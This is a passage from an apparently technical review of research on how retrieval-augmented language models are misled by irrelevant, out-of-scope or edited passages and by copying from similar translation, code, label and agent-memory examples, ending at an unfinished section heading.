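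They obtained irrelevant passages in two ways. The first was to take the highest-ranked Wikipedia passages from a dense retriever, with and without a reranker, and discard any that supported the correct answer. They detected these by searching for the answer string and using an entailment model, which classifies one text as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards another. They also tried subtracting the answer's embedding from the question's, which steers the search towards text close to the question and far from the answer.

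The second way was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passages. The first kind covers a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln's own birth date. The second describes a hypothetical situation with a different answer. The third mentions a wrong answer to deny it, and the fourth offers a wrong answer with a hedge such as "may have".

With every retrieval method, irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking had a higher distracting effect than those further down. Adding a reranker raised the effect in the top five positions. Amiraz and colleagues attribute this to selection, because whatever leads a retriever to rank an irrelevant passage highly can also mislead the generator. An irrelevant passage that the reranker also ranks highly has passed a stricter filter. Reranking doesn't necessarily lower accuracy overall, because it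 also moves gold passages up.

The reranked retriever supplied the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of questions another method supplied a more distracting one. Among the written passages, those that gave a wrong answer in hedged terms were the most distracting on average, and those on related topics were the least. A passage that only shares the question's topic therefore seems less dangerous than one that gives a specific wrong answer, even tentatively.

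In a RAG prompt, the irrelevant passage often appears alongside a relevant one. Amiraz and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions by adding a distractor to the gold passage, either a weak one (effect below 0.2) or a hard one (effect above 0.8). The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the gold passage alone and the percentage points lost when a distractor was added, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

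| Model | Correct with gold passage alone | Lost with a weak distractor | Lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |

Hard distractors lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points, even though the right answer was in the prompt. The largest model's score fell the least, but only slightly less than Llama-3.1-8B's.

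In one example, the question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage links the song to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor states that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The distracting effect of this passage was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Amiraz and colleagues argue that the effect depends mainly on the passage, because different models rank passages in much the same order. But models that agree on the order can still differ greatly in how often the passages mislead them.

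In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects with newer models and whole documents. They asked 270 questions about long PDF documents, converted to text, and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. The added documents were either on the same topic as the source or taken from unrelated questions, and the two kinds had similar lengths to separate the effect of topic from that of length. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 76.3% of the questions correctly from the source alone. With two added documents, its accuracy was 3.0 points lower when they were on topic than when they were unrelated, and with four, it was 4.1 points lower. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, the differences were at most 2.5 points and reversed direction between two and four added documents.

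The on-topic documents in that test had been filtered to exclude any that might contain the answer, and Luo and colleagues did not plant rival answers in them. A direct contradiction reduces accuracy more. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) used questions from MedQA, a medical examination dataset, and changed one document in a set that supported the right answer. Accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when the changed document conflicted with the others.

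### Training on the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues also used their hard distractors to fine-tune two Llama models. They trained on 800 Natural Questions items, each with five passages and the correct answer as the target. One training set used the retriever's top five results, and another used the reranker's. In the third set, half of the examples combined a relevant passage with the four most distracting passages from all the methods. The other half had the five most distracting passages and no relevant one, so the model could learn to answer these examples only from its parametric knowledge.

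The results for Llama-3.1-8B on other Natural Questions items, in percentages of correct answers, show both the benefit and the cost.

| Training passages | Test prompts without a relevant passage | Test prompts with one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrieved | 21.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| Reranked | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Hard distractors | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

Training on hard distractors helped most when the prompt had no relevant passage. When the prompt had one, the model scored 3.4 points lower than after training on reranked passages, so it had become slightly more likely to overlook good evidence. Llama-3.2-3B mostly avoided this drop. Its largest overall gain was about 7.5 points, on WebQuestions, where it answered 49.7% of questions correctly, compared with 42.1% after training on ordinary retrieved passages. The gains also appeared on the other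 two datasets not used in training, except that the larger model did no better on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity.

Hardness may not explain all of the improvement. Half of the hard examples lacked a relevant passage by design, while examples in the other two sets lacked one only when retrieval had failed. Some of the improvement could come from more training on answering without a relevant passage, and Amiraz and colleagues do not report a version in which the sets have equal proportions of such examples.

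### True passages out of scope and false passages in scope

The distractors so far differ in many ways at once, including which wrong answer they suggest. *MisleadQA* uses matched pairs that suggest the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short passages. For a question about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, the gold passage states the correct amount. The out-of-scope passage truthfully gives the amount for January 1, 2016. The counterfactual passage copies the gold passage but replaces the correct amount with the 2016 one. Both misleading passages therefore support the same wrong option. The other questions involve a wrong place, or a different person or thing with the same name.

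The researchers tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly without a passage, which left between 388 and 512. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which a model switched to the wrong option that the passage supported.

| Passages in the prompt | Out-of-scope passage | Counterfactual passage |
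|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| With the gold passage, both orders averaged | 0.9 | 21.0 |
| Gold passage first | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Misleading passage first | 1.4 | 38.1 |

The figure for out-of-scope passages depends heavily on one model. OLMo-2-13B switched answers in 72.8% of cases with an out-of-scope passage, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. All six switched more often with the counterfactual. The test with rearranged options showed that some of the supposedly known answers were guesses. When Wang and colleagues took a sample of 200 questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly under all three arrangements, the switching rate fell from 27.7% to 17.6% for out-of-scope passages and from 71.1% to 57.9% for counterfactuals. Reliably knowing the answer gives a model some protection, mainly against out-of-scope passages, which are true.

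The kind of mismatch also seems to matter. Out-of-scope passages misled the models in 7.6% of cases when the question was naturally written and the passage was about the wrong place, and in 73.6% when the passage was about a different entity with the same name. The sentence about Jason Gerhardt resembles the latter. However, all the same-name questions came from one dataset, so the difference may partly reflect that dataset's wording.

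Adding the gold passage almost eliminated errors from out-of-scope passages, probably because those passages do not contradict it. The model has only its own knowledge to decide between the gold passage and a counterfactual passage that contradicts it, and in this test that knowledge supported the gold passage.

Out-of-scope passages may mislead models because the models do not notice the mismatch. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking the models, in a separate request, whether each passage applied to its question. The models judged only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as not applicable, although every passage stated its date, place or entity. Models chose the wrong option in 66.1% of cases when they had misjudged the passage as applicable, and in 20.3% when they had judged it correctly. OLMo-2-13B again raises the latter average, since the other models ranged from 6.9% to 18.8%. Because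 the requests were separate, a model may have missed the mismatch while answering and noticed it only when asked.

A similar experiment shows why it helps to report refusals separately. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, supplied facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked entities) instead of passages, and required free-form answers. When the supplied facts were wrong, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right on only 8.2% of the questions it could answer alone, and Llama-3.1-8B on 12.0%. But Llama gave a wrong answer in only 19.9% of these cases and declined to answer in the rest. Low accuracy after a bad passage is therefore weak evidence of copying, because the model may have declined to answer. In *MisleadQA*, Llama-3.1-8B chose the planted answer in 77.8% of cases with a counterfactual passage, but the two tests differ in several ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

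### Passage order

When one passage was counterfactual, reversing the order of the passages changed the error rate by 34 points. This matters because RAG systems often put passages in the prompt in rank order. The counterfactual in *MisleadQA* is a copy of the gold passage with one value replaced, so a retriever that compares overall similarity would probably give the two nearly equal scores. Whether the model answers correctly could then depend on a negligible difference between those scores.

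It is unclear why the first passage has such an advantage. Wang and colleagues placed the passages after the question and its options, so the first passage was also the closest to the question. Putting the question at the end of the prompt would separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being close to the question, and might reverse the advantage.

Order matters much less when the other documents are merely irrelevant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one gold document at five different positions among 19 randomly chosen ones. In English, the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. They cite earlier research that found a drop of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5 when the gold document was in the middle. So newer models are much better at finding a relevant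 document anywhere in a long prompt, but when two passages contradict each other, a model that finds both still has to choose between them.

Reasoning before answering might reduce the order effect there too. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on 65 of Li and colleagues' questions, and they attributed 38.4% of these improvements to better handling of conflicting documents. Neither group measured whether reasoning removes the advantage of a false passage that comes first.

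### Instructions to abstain or to use only the context

A simple defence is to tell the model to decline when the passages do not support an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tests this with the GRAB-RAG benchmark, which gives the same question with five passages of varying quality. In the missing condition, all five are hard negatives. In the misleading condition, four are hard negatives and the fifth is a gold passage with the answer replaced. When the question is who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, the edited passage names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The model should decline in both conditions.

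With an explicit instruction to abstain, three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters each answered no more than 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing. In the misleading condition, they answered an average of 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name or value and only 3% were correct. The instruction tells the model to check whether the context contains enough information, and the passage about Anne Archer appears to contain enough.

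Setiawan compared five policies. In the table, "withheld" is the percentage of questions the model declined to answer, out of those it answered correctly from gold passages under the plain abstention instruction, so the zero in the second row is true by definition.

| Policy | Misleading questions answered | Withheld, five gold passages | Withheld, three gold and two hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
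| Answer from the context | 58.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Compare with the model's own answer | 13.3 | 49.8 | 55.7 |
| Check the passages with an entailment model | 14.0 | 31.0 | 51.4 |

Asking the model to reason about sufficiency helped only slightly, because this checks whether the passage has an answer, not whether that answer is true. The last two policies look for a conflict by asking the model to answer again without any passages. If this second answer is confident, the fourth policy abstains when it differs from the first. The fifth abstains when an entailment model finds that any passage contradicts the second answer.

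These checks catch most of the planted answers, but with five gold passages, the fourth policy also withheld about half of the answers that the model would have got right. This is probably because the models' own knowledge was poor. Without passages, they correctly answered only 12.0% of the questions used in the misleading condition, so a confident wrong answer from memory often overrode a good passage. When the answer from memory and the planted answer were wrong in the same way, the entailment check found no contradiction and accepted the error.

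The low figure of 12.0% also affects how to read the headline result, because GRAB-RAG mostly contains questions that its models cannot answer alone, whereas *MisleadQA* counts only questions that a model can. A model with no information about the song has little basis for rejecting a fluent passage that credits it to Anne Archer, and no other passage in the prompt contradicts that claim. Setiawan also counts every answer in the misleading condition as a failure, even a correct one. The experiment therefore shows that an instruction cannot supply missing knowledge, which is somewhat different from a model abandoning a correct answer that it can give alone.

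The models did better on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. Under the abstention instruction, Llama-3.1-8B answered 27.9% of the misleading questions on HotpotQA, compared with 74.3% on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that replacing a name often breaks the link between the two facts, so the passage no longer seems to answer the question.

Wang and colleagues tried a stricter instruction, telling models to use only applicable context, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if it was missing or contradictory. When the prompt contained only an out-of-scope passage, the rate of switching to the wrong answer fell from 29.3% to 15.1%. But abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, even though the models could all answer these questions without a passage. Even when the gold passage was the only one in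 the prompt, the instruction reduced correct answers from 98.7% to 91.3%.

Fasolino found a more extreme result with Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 83.7% of the questions correctly when asked to use its own knowledge. When instructed to answer only from the context, it got 77.6% right with the unaltered retrieved passages but none right with three true but irrelevant passages, abstaining in all 147 runs. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages, but replied that there was not enough information when the retrieved passages lacked the answer. The test covered only 37 different questions, and the first condition had to use a different instruction, but the drop from 83.7% to zero is too large for either to explain.

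Whether this counts as failure depends on the application. A tool that must support every statement with a company's own documents should decline to answer. By the standard of Yoran and colleagues, it is a failure, because irrelevant text has stopped the model from giving answers it could otherwise give. Abstaining also does not guarantee that a model has rejected a false passage. In Fasolino's runs, 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted value also included a statement that the context was insufficient.

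### Edited passages, small models and reasoning

Editing a passage allows a clean comparison, but edited passages may not represent ordinary retrieval errors. Setiawan checked 200 edits and found that 13% had broken the text, for example by inserting the wrong kind of name, which could make the edit easier for a model to detect. A real outdated page may also have an old date or an unreliable source that makes the error easier to detect. The passages in *MisleadQA* are single claims that state their scope explicitly, whereas longer documents often leave the date or place implicit, which could make a mismatch harder to notice. *MisleadQA*'s multiple-choice format also lists the wrong answer among the options even when no passage mentions it.

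Larger models can do considerably better. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, a benchmark unrelated to the similarly named *RAG-Stress*, tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects. For each question, they retrieved five documents, all altered in the same way. When the documents asserted wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.6% without retrieval to about 75%, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.1% to about 30%. Qwen was much easier to mislead even though it scored higher without retrieval. However, another Claude model produced the altered documents, which might have made them easier for Opus to resist.

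Yang and colleagues also report that uninformative filler does little harm. This finding is doubtful because the milder versions of the filler must still have revealed most of the answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 42.3% of the questions without documents and more than 96% with these versions.

*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) tested models on questions about public companies and found that irrelevant context made some large models much less accurate. In one group of questions, it turned 50% of GPT-5's previously correct answers and 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's into wrong ones. Claude's accuracy in its group was only about 25% before the irrelevant context was added, so many of the answers it lost may have been lucky guesses.

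The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. *IRB* found that reasoning models were more reliable than others when their own knowledge was right and the retrieved text was wrong. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared four models with reasoning on and off. In both modes, evidence with impossible statistics influenced their answers about as much as evidence with valid statistics. Reasoning may help a model compare a passage with what it knows, but not help it spot errors within the passage.

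*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in this group of experiments, but with misleading worked examples instead of passages. Each prompt contained a pseudoscientific rule, several examples that followed it, and a question to which the rule gave a false answer. Among responses that matched either the true answer or the rule's answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true one 55.1% of the time, Kimi K3 44.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%. Some of the answers that followed the rule may reflect a reasonable guess about what the user wanted, because the prompt did not tell the model to ignore the rule. In a set of Qwen3 base models, the examples had a larger effect than the statement of the rule. Removing the examples raised the share of true answers by an average of 29.8 points, while removing the statement raised it by 7.5.

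## Copying from retrieved examples in translation, problem solving and agent memory

A retrieved example contains a finished output for a similar task, whereas a passage about Jason Gerhardt leaves the generator to write the answer itself. Copying the example's output often gives a nearly correct answer, so the remaining errors are easy to miss.

In the earlier valve example, the stored French translation of "Open the valve before starting the pump" would be "Ouvrez la vanne avant de démarrer la pompe". The correct translation of "Close the valve before starting the pump" is "Fermez la vanne avant de démarrer la pompe", which differs only in the first of its eight words.

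Replacing the one word that differs is not always enough. "The valve is old and it leaks" translates into French as "La vanne est vieille et elle fuit". Changing "valve" to "pipe" changes four of the seven French words, giving "Le tuyau est vieux et il fuit", because the article, adjective and pronoun have to agree with the noun's gender.

### Translation memories

Professional translators have long used databases of such pairs, called translation memories. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Search Engine Guided Neural Machine Translation*, gave a neural translation model access to one. A search engine finds 100 stored sentences that share words with the input, and a fuzzy-match score ranks them:

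s = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer sentence)

The edit distance is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. The score compares only the source sentences, so both pairs above get 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, even though one stored translation needs one change and the other needs four. For each word of the output, the model can copy from the retrieved translations or produce its own word, and a learned gate weights the two options.

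Gu and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, the usual automatic score for translations. BLEU calculates the share of word sequences in the output that also occur in a human reference translation, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a penalty for output that is too short. If the system copies "Ouvrez la vanne avant de démarrer la pompe" unchanged, the shares are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, which gives a BLEU of 84. This translation reverses a safety instruction but still gets an excellent score, so BLEU probably understates the damage from copying a near match.

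The test sentences came from European Union law, which is very repetitive. Retrieval raised BLEU by 4.7 to 6.8 points across six translation directions, and the gain grew with the fuzzy-match score. Returning the best match's translation unchanged scored well below the model without retrieval, so the gain did not come from copying whole translations. In one example, the source mentioned the herbicide imazosulfuron and the date 25 April 2001, while the retrieved sentence had a different product and the date 7 March. The model took the word "review" for the French "examen" from the retrieved translation, but kept the product and date from the source.

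The memory in that experiment came from the same collection as the test sentences. Hoang, Sachan and colleagues (2022) tested mismatched memories in *Improving Robustness of Retrieval Augmented Translation via Shuffling of Suggestions*. Their model reads the input together with the translations of the k most similar stored sentences. They trained it on several domains, including medicine, law, software and religion. In the mismatched condition, they searched every domain's memory except the test sentence's own. The table gives BLEU averaged over all domains and values of k from 1 to 5.

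| Memory and training | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 37.6 | 55.9 |
| Wrong domain, standard training | 32.9 | 44.4 |
| Wrong domain, shuffled suggestions | 35.3 | 49.2 |
| Right domain, standard training | 41.3 | 56.6 |
| Right domain, shuffled suggestions | 41.2 | 56.4 |

With standard training, a memory from the wrong domain was worse than none. The largest loss was on religious texts in French. The model without a memory had already learned to translate these very well, scoring 86.9, but two suggestions from other domains reduced the score to 49.6.

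Shuffling changes only the training examples. Standard training always uses the k closest matches, so the model learns that copying usually works. With shuffling, the model gets k suggestions drawn at random from the ten closest, so with k = 3 it might get the second, sixth and ninth. These tend to resemble the correct translation less, so the model has to learn when not to use them. On the religious texts, shuffling brought the score with two wrong-domain suggestions back up to 81.8. But on average, a mismatched memory remained worse than none. Hoang and colleagues put the average gain for French at 5.8 points, but the two averages they report, 44.39 and 49.20, are only 4.8 apart.

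They conclude that shuffling makes the model more selective, but their evidence for this is weak. In the German test, they measured the share of words in the suggestions that also appeared in the output. Shuffling lowered this share by an average of 1.1 percentage points with wrong-domain suggestions and 1.6 points with right-domain ones. Relative to the starting levels, both reductions are about 5% to 6%. The model may have become more cautious about all suggestions rather than more selective, although a count of shared words is too crude to settle this.

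How much a model should rely on retrieved examples depends on how well it performs without them. *Improving Retrieval Augmented Neural Machine Translation by Controlling Source and Fuzzy-Match Interactions* (Hoang, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a general model that had not been trained on the specialised domains. On religious texts in French, the model scored 14.5 alone and up to 67.6 with a matching translation memory. A model trained to rely less on retrieved translations would have lost much of this gain.

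### Learning to ignore every suggestion

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation with Monolingual Translation Memory*, describe how training can produce the opposite failure. Their memory contains only sentences in the target language, and they train the retriever together with the translation model. The retriever starts with random weights, so nearly everything it returns at first is irrelevant, and the translation model learns to ignore the memory completely. The retriever's choices then no longer affect the output, so it gets no useful training signal and never improves.

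Their remedy is to train the retriever first on two easier tasks: picking the right translation of a sentence from a set of candidates, and predicting which words the translation contains. After this training, the full system scored 64.6 BLEU from German to English, compared with 60.8 without a memory.

*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) reports two failures in language models fine-tuned with worked examples in the prompt. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little when the prompt contained a close match. Models trained with the most similar examples used close matches well, but they did worse when there was none and were more prone to copying.

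One such model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, had to produce a Tamil translation of an English sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report. None of the five examples in the prompt was a close match. One was about a fire at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison, and its English sentence shared only the word "Iraq" with the one to be translated. The model copied that example's Tamil translation word for word.

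Malu and colleagues recommend mixing the two kinds of training. Half of their prompts contain random examples, a quarter contain the most similar ones, and a quarter combine one similar example with random ones. The combined prompts matter in principle because a model that sees only all-similar or all-random prompts could learn to copy when the examples are similar and ignore them when they are random, without ever comparing individual examples. They also add some examples that pair a paraphrase of the input with the correct output. But in their experiments, a plain mixture of random and similar prompts did about as well once they removed the paraphrases. The model with the mixed training did translate the sentence about the Study Group, but it mistranslated the group as Iraqi journalists.

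### Labels copied from the closest example

Models can also copy from examples without fine-tuning. During in-context learning, a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as product reviews labeled "great" or "terrible". *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the correct labels with random ones barely lowers accuracy, which suggests that models mainly use the examples to identify the topic and format.

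That result came from randomly chosen examples. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found that it does not hold for the examples most similar to the input, where random labels did much more damage. They called this the copying effect. In their illustration, the input is a review of a music player that is "not worth the price", and one example is a review of a player "not worth any price". When that example's label changes from "terrible" to "great", so does the model's prediction.

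One experiment measured copying by putting the test review itself among the examples, with either the right or the wrong label. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, repeated the label in 90.8% of cases when it was right and 73.9% when it was wrong. With ordinary examples, GPT-J misclassified fewer than one in five of these reviews, so most of the 73.9% must come from copying. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, repeated the wrong label in 81.7% of cases.

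Lyu and colleagues wanted to build prompts from unlabelled text, so they had to prevent the model from copying the labels of similar examples. When they used the sentences nearest to the input and gave them random labels, GPT-J averaged 58.5% accuracy on six datasets, compared with 61.0% with no examples. They then replaced each nearest sentence with the one next to it in the source text, which was usually on the same topic but less similar to the input. They also changed the labels to synonyms, such as "good" for "great", so that a copied label was not one of the permitted answers. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 65.8%.

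Repeating the label of an identical review may be correct, since the label may show how the user wants such reviews classified. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity with a task whose prompt fully determines the answer. The prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must give the form for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending from the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

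Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. After 336 to 630 billion tokens of training, the answers of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public intermediate versions, began to depend more on the word "many" in the question than on the conflicting example. The model did not choose the correct answer more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. It could therefore use the relevant part of the prompt long before it could reliably construct an answer that it couldn't copy from the prompt. Part of this behaviour depends on particular attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text.

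### One worked solution at different levels of similarity

If models mostly copy from close examples, an example should help with a mathematics problem only when both have the same answer. Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) tested this in *GitOfThoughts* with 200 hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model one worked solution, which was for the same problem, a paraphrase of it, another problem from the same subject, or an unrelated problem. A further test used problems that called for the same method with different numbers. They repeated all the tests with a 32-billion-parameter version. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no example.

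| Worked example | Average cosine similarity | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem | 1.00 | +12.0 | +28.5 |
| Paraphrase | 0.95 | +13.5 | +22.5 |
| Same method, different numbers | 0.72 | −4.1 | −3.6 |
| Same subject | 0.22 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Unrelated | 0.12 | −2.5 | +1.0 |

Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically distinguishable from zero. An example with the right method but a different answer did not help either model, so the gains seem to come from finding the answer in the example. But the smaller model did not always copy the answer, since it solved only about 65% of the problems correctly even when the prompt contained the exact solution.

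Shekar and colleagues conclude that examples help only above a cosine similarity of about 0.8. A system could use this threshold to avoid processing examples that don't help. The exact value is uncertain because the average similarities they tested jump from 0.72 to 0.95, and it would probably differ with another embedding model.

A threshold would not protect against false positives, though. Every near-duplicate in this experiment had the right answer, but a problem with one changed number could easily have a similarity above 0.8 and a different answer, just as the two sentences about the valve are nearly identical. Raising the threshold removes the examples that models mostly ignore and keeps those they are most likely to copy, so the system still has to check whether the remaining difference changes the answer.

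The threshold also does not carry over directly to translation, because a translator can reuse a single phrase from a partial match, while half of a numerical answer is useless. One of the useful matches that Gu and colleagues show has a fuzzy-match score of only 0.49.

### Agents that repeat their own past actions

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, may store each task with the actions it took and retrieve similar records later. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another predicts a path for a self-driving car, and the third identifies attacks in network traffic. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

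This correlation alone does not prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct solutions. A second experiment, with the driving agent, gives better evidence. The agent retrieved the same records, but the stored paths were replaced with the correct ones, and performance improved immediately. When the agent stored all its attempts, the gap between its performance with the original paths and with the corrected ones also widened over time. The agent was copying its earlier errors and storing the results, which it then copied in later tasks.

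The choice of which attempts to store made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that agree with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

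Storing everything produced by far the largest memory but worked less well than storing nothing new. The last row stands in for a careful human check by comparing with the correct answer, which an agent in use would rarely have.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results. Some of these closely resembled the new tasks but called for a different output, so they were false positives in the sense used here. Deletion raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were checked against known answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them, because the model sometimes removed good records.

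Many agents also store general rules that they infer from their records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a wrong rule can return after it is deleted. While the rule is in use, the agent acts on it and stores what it did. When the agent later looks for lessons in those records, it may infer the same rule again. Their direct evidence for this cycle is a set of associations between earlier and later rules, which fit the explanation but don't prove it.

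They also compared types of memory on new tasks, using three models and three benchmarks covering household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments. Storing only records of past attempts beat storing only rules in seven of the nine model-benchmark combinations, with near-ties in the other two. Adding rules to the records lowered success in seven of the nine. In the best design overall, the system kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for each task and discarded it afterwards.

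These results conflict somewhat with the mathematics experiment. Stored records raised success by 5 to 23 points over a basic agent without a memory, even though the test tasks were new. The records probably helped because household and shopping tasks share whole sequences of actions, so an agent can copy most of a procedure and change the object. The similarity of two task descriptions may therefore poorly predict how much of the old solution the agent can reuse.

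### Similar code

Many code-writing systems retrieve functions similar to the one they have to write. *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps a model add a function to an existing software project. It compared retrieving the preceding code in the same file, the existing functions that the new one should call, and the five most similar pieces of code in the project.

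Similar code made little difference on its own in most cases, but did clear harm when combined with code from the same file. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the model's first attempt passed all tests.

| Model and benchmark | Same file | Same file and similar code | Same file and functions to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, RepoExec | 29.0 | 22.5 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, CoderEval | 30.4 | 14.4 | 36.5 |
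| Gemini 1.5 Flash, RepoExec | 31.0 | 24.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, CoderEval | 23.0 | 13.9 | 25.2 |

The search for similar code even used the correct solution as a guide, which a real system could not do. *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* attributes the harm to top-five results that are similar only in appearance, because many projects contain no function that does nearly the same thing. The paper did not test random code of the same length, so some of the harm may come from the longer prompt rather than from copying.

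*An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) gives an example of such a near match. The task was to get a file's name without its extension, but the retrieved description covered only getting a file's name. Code that follows this example would run without an error but return the wrong string. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) suggests generating code without retrieval when the retrieved code is likely to conflict with the request. In the file name example, the system would have to detect that the retrieved description is missing the two words that exclude the extension.

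### Whether stronger models copy more

The studies' results differ on whether larger models copy more, partly because they measure different things. GPT-NeoX repeated wrong labels more often than the smaller GPT-J, which suggests that copying increases with size. In the mathematics experiment, the 32-billion-parameter model gained about twice as much from near-duplicates as the 7-billion one, but these examples were correct, so copying from them was the right thing to do. When the example had a different answer, the larger model lost no more than the smaller one, so it may have been better at recognising when the answer applied.

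*From Copying to Composition* found no consistent effect of model size. Pythia-12B preferred the copied ending, while Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller but newer model, preferred the correct one. Training seems to matter more than the number of parameters, which could also explain why older models such as GPT-J and GPT-NeoX are a poor guide to current ones.

Xiong and colleagues also saw experience-following in the somewhat stronger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. None of these experiments tested whether a leading 2026 model would copy the stored answer to a near-duplicate problem when that answer was wrong for the new one. The closest test is the earlier one, in which GPT-5.6 Sol still often followed pseudoscientific rules.

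## What happens inside the network when wrong context is present

The experiments so far compared a model's input with its answer. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also examine and change the computation in between to find out how a wrong passage alters the answer.

### Attention heads, the residual stream and logits

A language model keeps a vector for every token in its prompt. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Each head gives these tokens weights that sum to 1, and tokens with larger weights contribute more. The other main components, MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), work on one token's vector at a time and can add stored associations, such as facts about Germany at the token "Germany". After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position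 into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

Researchers can test whether an attention head matters by masking it, which means setting its output to zero or blocking its attention to certain tokens. They can also replace its output with the one it produces for a different prompt, such as the same question without the passage. If the answer changes, the head's output affected it, which is better evidence than a correlation. But other heads can compensate for a masked one, so a head may matter even if masking it changes nothing. Masking can also change the answer by putting the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. And a head that carries an error to the final position may not be where the error began.

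### Contextual entrainment

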